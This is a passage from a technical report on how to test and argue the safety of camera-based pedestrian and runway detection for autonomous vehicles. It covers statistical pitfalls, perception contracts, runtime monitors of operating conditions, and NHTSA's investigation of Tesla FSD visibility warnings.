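The size of the effect varies widely. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a study of drone flights, used 176 sequences made from 22 flight programs. These were equivalent to about 31 independent sequences for one measurement and 26 for another. In an example from *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026), 1,000 successive scans from a moving vehicle have a correlation of 0.99 between neighbours, and the error margin that accounts for this is 13 times as wide as one that treats the scans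 as independent. The paper recommends recalculating the result many times from randomly drawn stretches of the recording, which keeps related errors together. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) did this with whole videos, using 27,000 trials from 704 videos, and its error margins became up to 2.12 times as wide.

Changing what counts as one trial can eliminate nearly all of a test's definite verdicts. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* tested whether a lidar detector still met a limit on false detections when conditions changed. Counting each frame as a trial gave a definite verdict in 168 of 240 cases, but counting each continuous recording as one trial gave only 5. One of the datasets, nuScenes, has 150 validation recordings, too few to show that a detector meets a 1% limit even if it makes no errors. Only 24 of those recordings are of daytime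 rain.

Encounters can be related too. Suppose the shuttle's makers stage 300 encounters in heavy rain, 30 on each of ten evenings. All the encounters on a given evening share the same wet road and the same drops on the lens. If this produces a correlation of just 0.1 between encounters on the same evening, the design effect is 3.9, and the 300 encounters count as about 77 independent ones. Spreading them over more evenings would help more than adding encounters to the same ten evenings.

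Long runs without failure deserve particular suspicion. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates the lowest confidence that such a run can justify when an assessor has some doubt about independence. This confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero as the run gets longer. An unreliable system can also run for a long time without failing if the conditions stay easy.

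### What counts as a miss

A miss rate per frame and a miss rate per encounter can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 100 pedestrians each appear in 30 frames, and the detector misses them in 300 of those 3,000 frames, a miss rate of 10% per frame. If it misses each person in three scattered frames, the shuttle will probably confirm everyone. If it instead misses ten people in every frame, the shuttle confirms none of those ten.

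*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found a similar difference in simulations of a car following another vehicle. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much greater effect. *The missing link* (2021) adds that the relationship between errors in single frames and dangerous runs of errors can change with the conditions. If the shuttle's makers work out in daylight how many missed frames lead to a missed pedestrian, they cannot assume the same number applies in rain. Encounters are therefore the better unit for a safety claim, though frames are still useful for finding weaknesses.

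Scores for whole frames can also hide missed people. If a frame counts as a success when the detector finds anyone in it, the detector can miss other pedestrians in that frame without lowering its score. On the KITTI street images, the best detector in *RAMS* (2026) missed 41% of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, but its miss rate for frames was only 19.5%.

Testers also need a rule for deciding whether a detection matches a person. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the detector's box and the correct box divided by the total area they cover. A person 30 m from the shuttle is about 33 pixels wide in the illustrative camera's image. If the detector draws a box of the right size but 12 pixels to one side, the IoU is 21 / 45, or about 0.47. Under the common threshold of 0.5, this counts as a miss, although the box is only 18 cm off and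 the shuttle would brake in time.

The rules differ between datasets. KITTI requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars, while nuScenes uses the distance between box centres. *ROD-Dataset* (2026) argues that an imprecise box is still a success for a device that warns distracted or visually impaired pedestrians about obstacles. The shuttle's makers could be similarly lenient about sideways errors, but should count a miss if the detector places someone so far beyond their true position that the shuttle would brake too late. They have to choose the rule before scoring, since a more lenient one can turn a fail into a pass.

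They also have to report false alarms. A detector's makers can usually reduce misses by accepting detections with lower confidence scores, but this produces more false alarms. In *RAMS*, the share of road users found rose from 24% with the smallest detector to 59% with the largest, but the share of detections that were correct fell from 62% to 34%. Makers can just as easily reduce false alarms by requiring higher confidence scores, but the detector then misses more. In the lidar study, confidence thresholds that kept false detections below 1% after a change of conditions also rejected at least 71% of the correct detections.

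The shuttle's makers should therefore fix one confidence threshold and measure both kinds of error with it. They can report misses as a share of pedestrians, but false alarms can occur on an empty street, so those are better reported per hour. If false alarms are independent, 100 hours without one would show with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the rate is below about 3 per 100 hours.

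The test log should also record the type of each error. Salako and Muhammad show that recording only that a failure occurred can make an assessor too optimistic. In one of their examples, a single failure interrupts a long successful run. An assessor who ignores the failure's type would conclude that a modest number of further successes will restore 95% confidence. Distinguishing misses from false alarms can make the required number about 1,000 times as large, and under weaker assumptions no number is enough.

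### Averages and how often each condition occurs

Imagine that the detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians in 23 combinations and 20% in combination 16, which is dusk with haze, heavy rain and a dirty lens. The plain average is

(23 × 0.5% + 20%) / 24 ≈ 1.3%

Someone who saw only this figure might think the detector was almost good enough everywhere. The average also treats all 24 combinations as equally common. To estimate how many people the shuttle will miss in a year, the makers have to weight each miss rate by exposure, the share of pedestrian encounters that happen in that combination. If combination 16 accounts for 0.2% of encounters, the weighted average is

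0.998 × 0.5% + 0.002 × 20% ≈ 0.54%

This is a better estimate for the route, but it is comfortably below the 1% limit and so hides the failure even more effectively.

Rare conditions therefore need their own limit. Wiesbrock makes the same argument about groups of people. In his example, a train's detector may miss at most 1 person in 100 million. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average miss rate is almost exactly at the limit, but the rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit.

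Separate limits also protect against mistakes in the weights. If the detector misses less than 1% of people in every combination, its weighted average miss rate is below 1% no matter how often each combination occurs. An unusually foggy winter would not invalidate the claim, as long as the encounters within each combination resemble those in the test.

The weights have to come from records of the route, because the makers decide what goes into the test. As with the cat and dog classifier, changing the mix of cases changes the average even if the system stays the same. Salvi and colleagues took the frequency of each group of conditions from their image dataset, so their overall error rate describes that dataset and may not match any particular road.

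Hours of service are an imperfect substitute for encounters, since fewer people are out in heavy rain. The makers need to count pedestrians without using the shuttle's own detector. If 1,000 people cross in combination 16 and the detector misses 20% of them, it will count only 800. The worse it performs in a combination, the less weight that combination will get. People checking footage from fixed cameras can provide an independent count.

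Weighting old test results also changes how certain they are, as Wiesbrock warns. Suppose the makers stage 300 encounters in each combination, 7,200 in all, but 55% of real encounters happen in combination 1. The 300 encounters staged in that combination then get 55% of the weight in the average. If miss rates are similar across combinations, the weighted average is less precise than one from 1,000 encounters drawn at random on the route.

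Herd and colleagues found a related effect in their street images. They estimated the share of people detected in two ways, once across all conditions and once by combining estimates for separate conditions, and both gave 65.3%. But the second estimate was about 21 times as uncertain by their measure, because it accounted for scarce data in some conditions and for doubt about how often each condition occurs.

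### A specimen results table

The following illustrative table covers seven of the shuttle's 24 combinations. The upper limit is the highest miss rate compatible with the results at 95% confidence. The makers write "met" if the upper limit is below 1%, "not met" if the corresponding lower limit is above 1%, and "not shown" otherwise.

| Combination | Encounters tested | Misses | Upper limit on miss rate | Pedestrians met per year | Verdict |
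|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: daylight, clear, light rain, clean lens | 2,000 | 4 | 0.46% | 55,000 | Met |
| 9: dusk, clear, light rain, clean lens | 1,100 | 1 | 0.43% | 12,000 | Met |
| 11: dusk, clear, heavy rain, clean lens | 320 | 0 | 0.93% | 2,000 | Met |
| 12: dusk, clear, heavy rain, dirty lens | 150 | 21 | 20% | 300 | Not met |
| 17: night, clear, light rain, clean lens | 400 | 3 | 1.9% | 6,000 | Not shown |
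| 23: night, hazy, heavy rain, clean lens | 60 | 0 | 4.9% | 50 | Not shown |
| 24: night, hazy, heavy rain, dirty lens | 0 | none | none | 10 | Not shown |

Exposure matters even where the detector meets the limit. At the measured rates, the shuttle would miss about 110 people a year in combination 1 and 42 in combination 12. The total is higher in combination 1 because the shuttle encounters far more people there, but it is 70 times as likely to miss any given person in combination 12.

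The detector missed no one in combination 23, but a detector that misses 4% of people would produce the same result about 9% of the time, and one that misses 0.1% would do so 94% of the time. Calling this a pass would reward the makers for testing less, since they could avoid misses by staging no encounters. Calling it a fail might send engineers looking for a fault that does not exist. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* uses a similar third verdict, "not determined", and recommends collecting more independent data and treating the condition as unverified in the meantime. For the shuttle, this means not claiming normal operation in combination 23.

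Combination 17's measured miss rate of 0.75% is below the 1% limit, but too close to it for 400 encounters to show that the true rate is also below 1%. If the true rate is 0.75%, the makers would need about 4,500 encounters to show this. They might do better to improve the detector first.

### Many verdicts at once

Each limit in the table has 95% confidence on its own. If the true miss rate were 1% in all 24 combinations, and the makers staged 299 encounters in each, the chance of at least one passing by luck would be about 70%. The lidar study recommends dividing the permitted error probability by the number of verdicts that a safety argument relies on. With 24 verdicts, 5% becomes about 0.2%, and each combination needs 615 encounters without a miss instead of 299. The total is 14,760 encounters, a little over twice as many. At this standard, combination 11 would change from "met" to "not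 shown", while combinations 1 and 9 would still pass.

The makers can use the ordinary limits if they will start the service only when all 24 combinations pass, because a single bad combination is enough to stop them and has at most a 5% chance of passing. If they intend to operate in whichever combinations pass, they should apply the correction, because they are choosing combinations based on the results.

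Sharing evidence between combinations can also reduce the testing. The shuttle will rarely meet combination 24, so a statistical model might estimate the miss rate there from the effects of darkness, haze, rain and dirt in other combinations. This assumes that the effects combine in a regular way. Suppose the detector misses 0.5% of people at dusk with light rain and a clean lens, and that heavy rain and a dirty lens each double this to 1% on their own. A model that multiplies the effects would predict 2% for both together. If dirt holds the water on the lens, the true rate could be 20%, and only tests of that combination would reveal it.

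Models can also pull unusual results towards the average. For example, a model might start every combination at an estimated miss rate of 0.5%, with the weight of 100 encounters. If the detector misses 4 of 22 people in a new combination, or 18%, the model's estimate is (0.5 + 4) / (100 + 22) ≈ 3.7%. That estimate is reasonable if the combination resembles the others and the four misses were bad luck, but dangerously low if the combination is different.

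Herd and colleagues keep their conditions separate, but still need a starting assumption for each one. Their test images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Starting from a neutral estimate of 50%, they calculated a 33% chance of detecting such a truck and reported a very large uncertainty. The 33% comes almost entirely from the starting assumption. The shuttle's makers can use estimates like this to decide where to test next, but combination 24 should remain "not shown" until they have tested it.

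## Using measured error instead of assumed correctness in a safety argument

The makers of the hypothetical shuttle can now measure how often its detector errs in each combination of conditions. Safety also depends on how the shuttle reacts to what the detector reports, so a miss rate alone doesn't show that the shuttle is safe. They need an argument that connects the detector's errors to the shuttle's reactions.

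### The shortcut and what replaces it

Engineers have an established way to prove that a controller, the program that steers and brakes, is safe. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes how they write a simplified model that allows everything the real surroundings could do, then show that the controller stays safe in that model. The proof usually relies on an invariant, a property that holds at the start and after every later step. For the shuttle, the invariant could be that the nearest person ahead is always at least the shuttle's stopping distance away.

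The shortcut is to assume that the controller always receives the true distance. The shuttle could then wait until a person is exactly 17.5 m away before it brakes, and would stop just in time. But if the detector places the person 1.5 m too far away, the real distance at that moment is 16 m. The shuttle covers 5 m before its brakes act and 11 m while braking, and reaches the person at

√(10² − 2 × 4 × 11) ≈ 3.5 m/s

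The proof is valid, but it applies only when perception is correct. It therefore has the same weakness as a circular definition of normal conditions.

A perception contract replaces the assumption that perception is correct with a bound on how wrong it may be under stated conditions. The safety argument then needs both correctness and conformance. Correctness means that the controller keeps the vehicle safe as long as perception stays within the bound, which engineers can prove mathematically. Conformance means that perception stays within the bound under those conditions. Astorga and colleagues explain that nobody can prove conformance formally, because there is no formal description of which images correspond to which scenes. Engineers have to test it on images for which they know the correct answer.

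The permitted error depends on what the vehicle can tolerate. A lane-keeping car can tolerate a larger error in the middle of the lane than at the edge. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues had already built approximate models of perception from safety requirements, data and an analysis of the software that uses the estimates.

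The invariant sometimes has to change too. In an example from Astorga and colleagues, the invariant requires a car to move closer to the centre line at every step. Very close to the line, even an extremely accurate system may misjudge which side the car is on and steer the wrong way. Engineers can solve this by applying the invariant only when the car is far enough from the line.

Checking perception against a contract also reveals errors that counting accidents would miss. If the shuttle's detector places a person 3 m too far away while the shuttle is moving at 5 m/s on a dry road, the shuttle may still stop in time, and no accident would be recorded. The same error at 10 m/s could injure someone.

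### A contract for the shuttle

Suppose the makers decide that the shuttle should never brake more than 3 m earlier than necessary, because braking earlier would make it stop too often for people who have time to cross. They can then allow the estimated distance to a person to be wrong by up to 1.5 m in either direction. Their contract requires this accuracy for anyone within 30 m, in every combination of conditions they call normal.

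An estimate of 19 m then means that the person is between 17.5 and 20.5 m away. The shuttle needs 17.5 m to stop, so it must start braking when the estimate reaches

17.5 + 1.5 = 19 m

That sum is the whole proof of correctness for a person standing still. Evidence that the perception system meets its contract has to come from staged encounters in which testers compare its estimates with the mannequin's surveyed position. If no error exceeds 1.5 m in 299 independent encounters, testers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of encounters breach the contract.

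The bound can vary with conditions. If the safety argument allows an error of 3 m in haze, the shuttle must start braking in haze at an estimated distance of 20.5 m.

### What the bound leaves out

If the detector never reports a person, it makes no distance estimate that could be wrong, so a detector that always reports an empty road would satisfy this contract. The makers therefore need to add a detection requirement, such as the earlier one to confirm 99.9% of pedestrians in time, and a limit on false alarms.

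The bound also leaves out delays and the person's movement. The shuttle examines images a quarter of a second apart. If one estimate is 19.1 m, the shuttle does not brake, and it travels another 2.5 m before the next estimate. If the software takes, for example, 0.1 s to process an image, the shuttle travels another metre before the estimate is ready. Someone walking towards the shuttle at 1.5 m/s covers about 5 m during these delays and the 3 s the shuttle takes to stop.

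| What the makers allow for | Extra distance | Estimate at which braking must begin |
|---|---|---|
| Distance error only | | 19 m |
| Time between images | 2.5 m | 21.5 m |
| Processing time | 1 m | 22.5 m |
| A person walking towards the shuttle | 5 m | 27.5 m |

The original plan was to collect five images between 30 m and 17.5 m and confirm a person after three detections. If braking may have to begin at 27.5 m, the shuttle has almost no time to do this. It would have to detect people from further away or drive more slowly. At 7 m/s, the same calculation gives a braking point of about 17.5 m, which leaves time for all five images.

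In a real experiment in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023), a small quadcopter had to land on a pad and switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm wide. It located the pad with a camera and itself with a motion-capture system, and the main source of error was that the two were not synchronised. The researchers trained a neural network to turn each estimate of the pad's position into a region that should contain the true position. They call this an inverse perception contract because it works from the estimate back to the truth, as the shuttle does when it treats 19 m as "at least 17.5 m".

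Sun and colleagues penalised large regions during training, because a region as large as the room would always contain the pad but would be useless for landing. The resulting regions missed the true position in fewer than 0.2% of test cases. The quadcopter landed safely when it used these regions and failed when it relied on the raw estimates.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies the idea to simulated cars that follow another vehicle. The car acts as if the most dangerous position consistent with the estimate were the true one. This prevented 33 of 45 safety violations (73%), and the corrected trips took only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers suggest that the other 12 violations may have occurred because the learned regions did not always contain the true position; a contract gives little protection where perception does not satisfy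 it.

### Refining the contract and the conditions together

The shuttle's makers chose their conditions first and then wrote a contract. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm, DaRePC, that searches for both at once.

1. Take the full range of conditions, draw random positions and conditions from it, and run the perception software on each.
2. Fit a contract to the results. For every true position, it gives a typical estimate and a radius around that estimate, wide enough to contain a chosen share of the samples.
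3. Calculate everywhere the aircraft could go if perception gave any estimate that the contract allows.
4. If the aircraft always stays within the required region, return the contract and the conditions. If at some moment every possible position is outside that region, return a counterexample.
5. If only some positions are outside, divide the set of starting positions into smaller sets, cut the conditions back towards a nominal condition in which the system works, and fit a new contract.

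The number of samples comes from a standard formula,

*n* = ln(1/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

where *ε* is the tolerated gap between the share measured in the sample and the true share, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the true share is lower than that gap allows. With a gap of 1% and a chance of 0.1%, this gives about 34,500 samples. Li, Yang and colleagues used 40,000.

The first test of the algorithm used a simulated aircraft that landed by camera. The aircraft started about 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m, and descended at 3° and 10 m/s. A neural network found key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turned them into the aircraft's position and attitude. The aircraft had to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. In the second test, a simulated drone had to fly through a series of gates in a laboratory, using images from a photorealistic model of the room.

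| | Landing | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions varied | Surrounding light, angle of the sun | Fog, surrounding light |
| Share of estimates required to fit the contract | 90% | 70% |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Share that fitted | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Failed flights inside the conditions found | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 |
| Failed flights outside them | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The landing result shows why separate limits on each condition can be inadequate. The algorithm removed much of the range where the surrounding light was very dim or very bright. It also removed an area where the light was close to its nominal level and the sun was at an angle of about 14–23°, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. At the same angle, when the surroundings were dimmer, sunlight made up for the lack of light and the system worked. A rule that allowed the nominal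 light level and every sun angle would have included the dangerous glare.

The result also depended on the starting position. The analysis succeeded for starting heights of 118–122 m. When Li, Yang and colleagues widened this range to 100–140 m and allowed more variation in distance, the algorithm found a counterexample, and all 30 simulated flights from those starting positions failed.

The successful flights are weaker evidence than the word "proved" suggests. The proof requires every estimate to fit the contract, but only 29,590 of about 30,000 did in the 30 landings, so roughly 14 estimates per landing did not. The aircraft still landed successfully each time, although one flight left the region that the algorithm had calculated. By the rule of three, 30 flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

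### Contracts for stable flight

DaRePC checks whether an aircraft stays within a region. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) checks whether it returns towards its intended path after drifting away. The paper uses a Lyapunov function, which gives a single number for how far the aircraft is from where it should be. If that number keeps falling, the aircraft must be getting closer to its path, just as a marble in a bowl gets closer to the bottom as its height falls.

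The number here is half the square of the position error, plus a term for errors in the aircraft's angles. The researchers want the aircraft to come within 3.6 m of its path, so they set the target at ½ × 3.6² = 6.48. A contract is correct if the number falls whenever it is above 6.48, for every permitted estimate the controller could receive. At or below 6.48, the number may rise or fall, for the same reason that the lane-keeping rule does not apply close to the centre line.

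The DaReLPC algorithm fits a contract in the same way as DaRePC. It then divides the possible positions and angles into small cells and uses a program called CROWN to calculate an upper bound on the number's rate of change in each cell. If these bounds don't guarantee that the number falls everywhere outside the target, the algorithm narrows the conditions and tries again. Large perception errors make this hard to prove for every possible position, so engineers specify a region to check, and the result doesn't cover an aircraft that leaves it.

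Li, Ji and colleagues again simulated a landing from 2.3 km. One set of images came from the robot simulator Gazebo, with the same ranges of light and sun angle as before. The other came from Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with changes in light and added snow. The algorithm found conditions for stable flight in both sets. These conditions formed irregularly shaped areas, so a separate range for each variable would not describe them accurately.

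Newer methods improve the proof of correctness but still depend on the error bound. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) checks a controller against the worst possible sequence of perception errors. *VISION-SLS* (2026) plans a path and designs a controller together. It was safe in 100% of tests on a small autonomous racing car, compared with 93% reported for an earlier method. Its guarantee still holds only if the error bound is valid.

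### Turning test data into a probability of collision

Engineers can put a fixed bound on distance errors, but they need probabilities to describe missed detections. They can build a model in which the detector finds an obstacle with a probability that depends on its distance, and use it to calculate the chance of a collision. If they use the detection rates from their tests directly, random variation in the data can make the system look safer than it is.

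Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace each rate with an interval, in three steps.

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin, strict enough for all the intervals to hold together at the chosen confidence.
3. Widen each interval to allow for changes in the detection rate within the bin. To estimate these changes, they fit a smooth curve to all the data and take the difference between its highest and lowest points in that bin.

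Suppose the shuttle's makers use five distance bins, and the detector finds people in 190 of 200 independent images taken between 20 and 25 m, or 95%. For all five intervals to hold at once with 95% confidence, each needs 99% confidence, which gives a range of 89.6–98.1% for this bin. If the fitted curve falls 5 percentage points across the bin, from 97% at 20 m to 92% at 25 m, the makers widen the range by that amount at each end, capped at 100%, to get 84.6–100%.

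The difference in detection rate matters when the shuttle has to detect a person in at least three of five images to confirm them. If the images were independent, this rule would miss about 0.12% of people at a detection rate of 95% per image, and about 2.9%, or 25 times as many, at 84.6%. For a cautious safety argument, the makers have to use the 2.9% figure until they have more data.

More bins would reduce the widening in the third step, but each would contain fewer images and so have a wider confidence interval.

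Cleaveland and colleagues tested their method on an emergency-braking system in the driving simulator CARLA. They drove a car towards a parked car 500 times at a constant 6 m/s and collected 181,000 detection results. They then let the system brake in 500 further runs, each starting 50 m away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of these, so the true chance of a collision was probably 62–70%. The full method's range for this chance included the true value for every bin width they tried. A version without the third step did so only with narrow bins, and a model that used the measured rates alone never did. Although the braking system was plainly unsafe, the method is useful because it described that system correctly.

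The guarantee depends on the fitted curve capturing how much the detection rate changes within each bin. The second step also treats the 181,000 results as independent, although they came from only 500 drives. Intervals that accounted for this would be wider.

### Working from the system down to the model

The shuttle's makers derived a limit on misses in single images from a tolerable failure rate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, by Ganesh Pai, does the same for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows a missed sign in 4 of 10,000 flights. An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 for each encounter with a sign.

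The system has time to examine 12 images before it must warn the crew, given a taxiing speed of 30 knots and a pilot reaction time of 3 s. Pai counts a sign as confirmed after at least six detections. If the results are independent, the model is allowed to miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images. Pai sets the limit at 10% to leave a margin, which by the same calculation reduces the chance of failing to confirm a sign to about 1 in 20,000.

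To measure the model's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, half of that margin, testers would need 26,393 independent samples. This number is conservative because the formula works for any distribution of data.

Successive images of a sign, like those of a pedestrian, are not independent. Pai acknowledges this and argues that engineers may assume independence when setting the requirements, but not when verifying that the system meets them. In the worst case, a model that met the 10% requirement would miss 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

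Pai also assumes that the camera is working and calibrated, and that nothing in the scene resembles the sign. The shuttle's makers could not make the assumption about the camera, because the lens is dirty in half of their 24 combinations.

### Whether refinement brings back the circle

DaRePC removes conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, which looks much like defining normal conditions as those in which the model works. The algorithm can also keep removing conditions until little remains except the nominal one, in which the system is already known to work. If the aircraft can land safely in that condition, the algorithm should eventually find a safe set. Finding one is therefore weak evidence of good perception unless engineers also report how large the set is.

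Li, Yang and colleagues show the effect of cutting in a separate test with 80,000 samples.

| Rounds of refinement | Samples left | Share that fitted the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 | 85.9% |
| 3 | 71,215 | 87.5% |
| 6 | 62,638 | 89.1% |

Six rounds tightened the contract and brought a larger share of the estimates within it, but they also removed 22% of the samples. A reader who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that the perception software had improved.

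Even so, the landing study was not circular. The researchers based the boxes in which the aircraft must stay on the needs of a safe landing, and did not enlarge them when perception did badly. They described the remaining conditions by light and sun angle, so anyone can tell whether a condition is included without running the perception software. They also flew new simulations inside those conditions, any of which could have failed, and published a map of the conditions they had removed. The study identifies conditions in which the system was measured to perform well, but it doesn't show that an aircraft will never have to land in others, such as the glare of a low sun.

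The same procedure would become circular if the shuttle's makers removed combinations until the 1.5 m contract held, called the rest normal, and did not mention the cuts. Some of the remaining combinations would also have passed by luck, so the makers need fresh data after the last cut.

Makers can make the argument circular again without changing the operating conditions, by choosing an error target to suit the software. Li, Yang and colleagues required only 70% of the drone's estimates to meet its contract, because the perception software was so sensitive. That is reasonable in research, but a target chosen this way is no longer based on what safety requires. If the shuttle's errors in haze reach 2.5 m, its makers may widen the contract to match, provided they also move the start of braking from 19 m to 20 m and recheck the rest of the argument. If they widen the contract but still brake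 at 19 m, the perception system will meet its contract and the shuttle may still hit someone.

### Assumptions that remain

The measured share of estimates that fit the contract depends on which conditions the testers sampled. In the landing study, 92.4% of estimates fitted when the researchers drew positions at random, and 98.6% did so during simulated landings. For the drone, the figures were 72.4% and 93.6%. The share rose both times, but a winter with more low sun than the samples contained could lower it. Li, Yang and colleagues note that their guarantee makes sense only if conditions in service follow the same distribution as the samples. Yun and Azizan (2026), in *ATOM-CBF*, warn that learned perception often fails on sensor data unlike anything in its training data.

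The samples also vary only the conditions that someone thought to include. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the important ones. The landing results from Li, Yang and colleagues vary only light and sun angle, so they don't cover a wet runway that reflects the sun.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated images. In Gazebo the sun is a spotlight, and its glare may not look like glare in a real lens. The simulated light level, which runs from 0.2 to 1.2, is a software setting with no fixed equivalent in lux, so an airport could not use a light meter to check whether the level was above 0.6. Engineers would first have to photograph a real runway at measured light levels and find the settings that produce matching images. They would then need to compare the perception errors on the real and simulated images, because images that look alike to people may still produce different errors.

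The proof of correctness also depends on the model of the vehicle. The shuttle can stop in 17.5 m if it slows by 4 m/s every second. If worn brakes reduce this to 3.5 m/s, it needs 19.3 m, and braking at an estimate of 19 m could be too late even if the estimate is exactly right.

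## Checking during operation that conditions are still normal

The hypothetical shuttle's contract, like its measured miss rates, applies only in the conditions its makers have defined. If fog forms during a trip and nothing detects it, the shuttle will keep driving at 10 m/s based on tests in clearer air. Hodge and colleagues point out that safety guarantees may not hold once a system leaves its ODD, and that in complex surroundings it is hard to know when this happens. A runtime monitor is a device or program that judges during operation whether conditions or outputs are still acceptable.

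The simplest monitor would use pictures from the shuttle's own camera, but this can make the definition of normal circular again. Suppose the makers treat conditions as normal unless the camera's software detects fog. If the software fails to detect the fog, conditions count as normal even though the pictures show almost nothing. Thick, even fog is fairly easy to recognise because it turns the whole picture grey. Low sun or a cloud of dust is harder to recognise because it can hide a car ahead while leaving the rest of the picture sharp.

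### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving steers and brakes a car while a human driver supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began using cameras alone instead of cameras and radar. It also added software called the degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, is investigating whether that software works.

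NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 and upgraded it on 18 March 2026. Its summary of the first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings where warnings were absent or late. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, so both the detector and the monitor failed.

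Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it might have prevented them. The update would apparently not have changed the other six.

The investigation is now an Engineering Analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall. In its opening summary for this stage, NHTSA raises the estimated number of vehicles from 2.4 million to 3.2 million and adds six recent incidents for analysis. The agency is concerned about both the original and the updated software.

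The agency's questions have also changed. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the main concern was how FSD itself performs in poor visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, concentrates on whether the system detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time. Its 24 requests cover, among other things:

- the time from when an obstruction comes into view to when the system recognises it, and from there to an alert
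- how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare
- which conditions the system cannot recognise at all
- counts of correct, missed and false alarms
- why Tesla changed an alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime
- all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us"

NHTSA also asks whether some public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". If the operating domain included all conditions, a monitor would have no boundary to check.

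The letter's definition of reduced visibility is partly circular. It covers circumstances that the car cannot clear, such as dust or bright light, and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. This definition works for collecting crashes, but it would be a poor basis for testing the warning software because it would exclude fog in which FSD happened to classify everything correctly. The request about detection distances avoids this problem because it calls for measurable values such as visibility range and fog density.

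Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. By early December, neither Tesla nor NHTSA appeared to have published a reply or an outcome. Parts of the evidence may never become public, because Tesla asked the agency in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) to withhold marked sections of the company's first response. NHTSA calls the problem an "alleged defect", and an open investigation is not a finding that a defect exists.

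The nine crashes also can't show how often the warnings fail, because crash reports leave out drives on which a warning came in time and there was no crash. Some crashes may be missing too, since Tesla said limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but calculating a failure rate for the warnings would require the mileage in fog and glare.

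### Where a monitor can get its information

The shuttle's makers could use five kinds of monitor.

| Monitor | What it can detect | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| External measurements | Light, rain or visibility outside the stated limits | Local conditions away from the instrument, and variables nobody listed |
| Sensor self-test | Dirt, blur, a loose mounting or a failed part | Fog and glare, in which the camera itself works properly |
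| Second type of sensor | Objects that the camera missed | Weather or obstacles that affect both sensors |
| Statistics of the input | Images unlike the training data | Ordinary-looking images on which the detector fails |
| Vision-language model | Conditions that people have described in words | Anything that the picture does not show clearly |

External measurements come closest to the definition of normal conditions, because the monitor can use the same kinds of instrument and the same limits as the makers' table. Their main weakness is the location of the instruments. The shuttle's visibility sensors are at only two stops, so they could miss fog by the river.

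A self-test checks the equipment. For example, software can look for a patch of the image that stays the same while the street moves past, which is probably dirt on the lens. But checking each part separately may not be enough. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that treats temperatures as Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. Every part could pass its own test while the system still used wrong data.

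Radar waves pass through fog much better than light does, so a radar can detect a person whom the camera has missed. However, comparing the two sensors can reveal fog only when there is something to detect. On an empty foggy street, neither sensor detects anyone, and the shuttle drives on at full speed. Their outputs differ only once a pedestrian is within range, which may be too late for a gentle stop. A radar is therefore more useful as an extra detector than as a way to check that the air is clear.

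### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a small runway detector, which they had trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images, meaning that it missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place.

- The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the landing cone. It does not use the image.
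- The out-of-distribution monitor measures four properties of the image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme by the standards of the training data.
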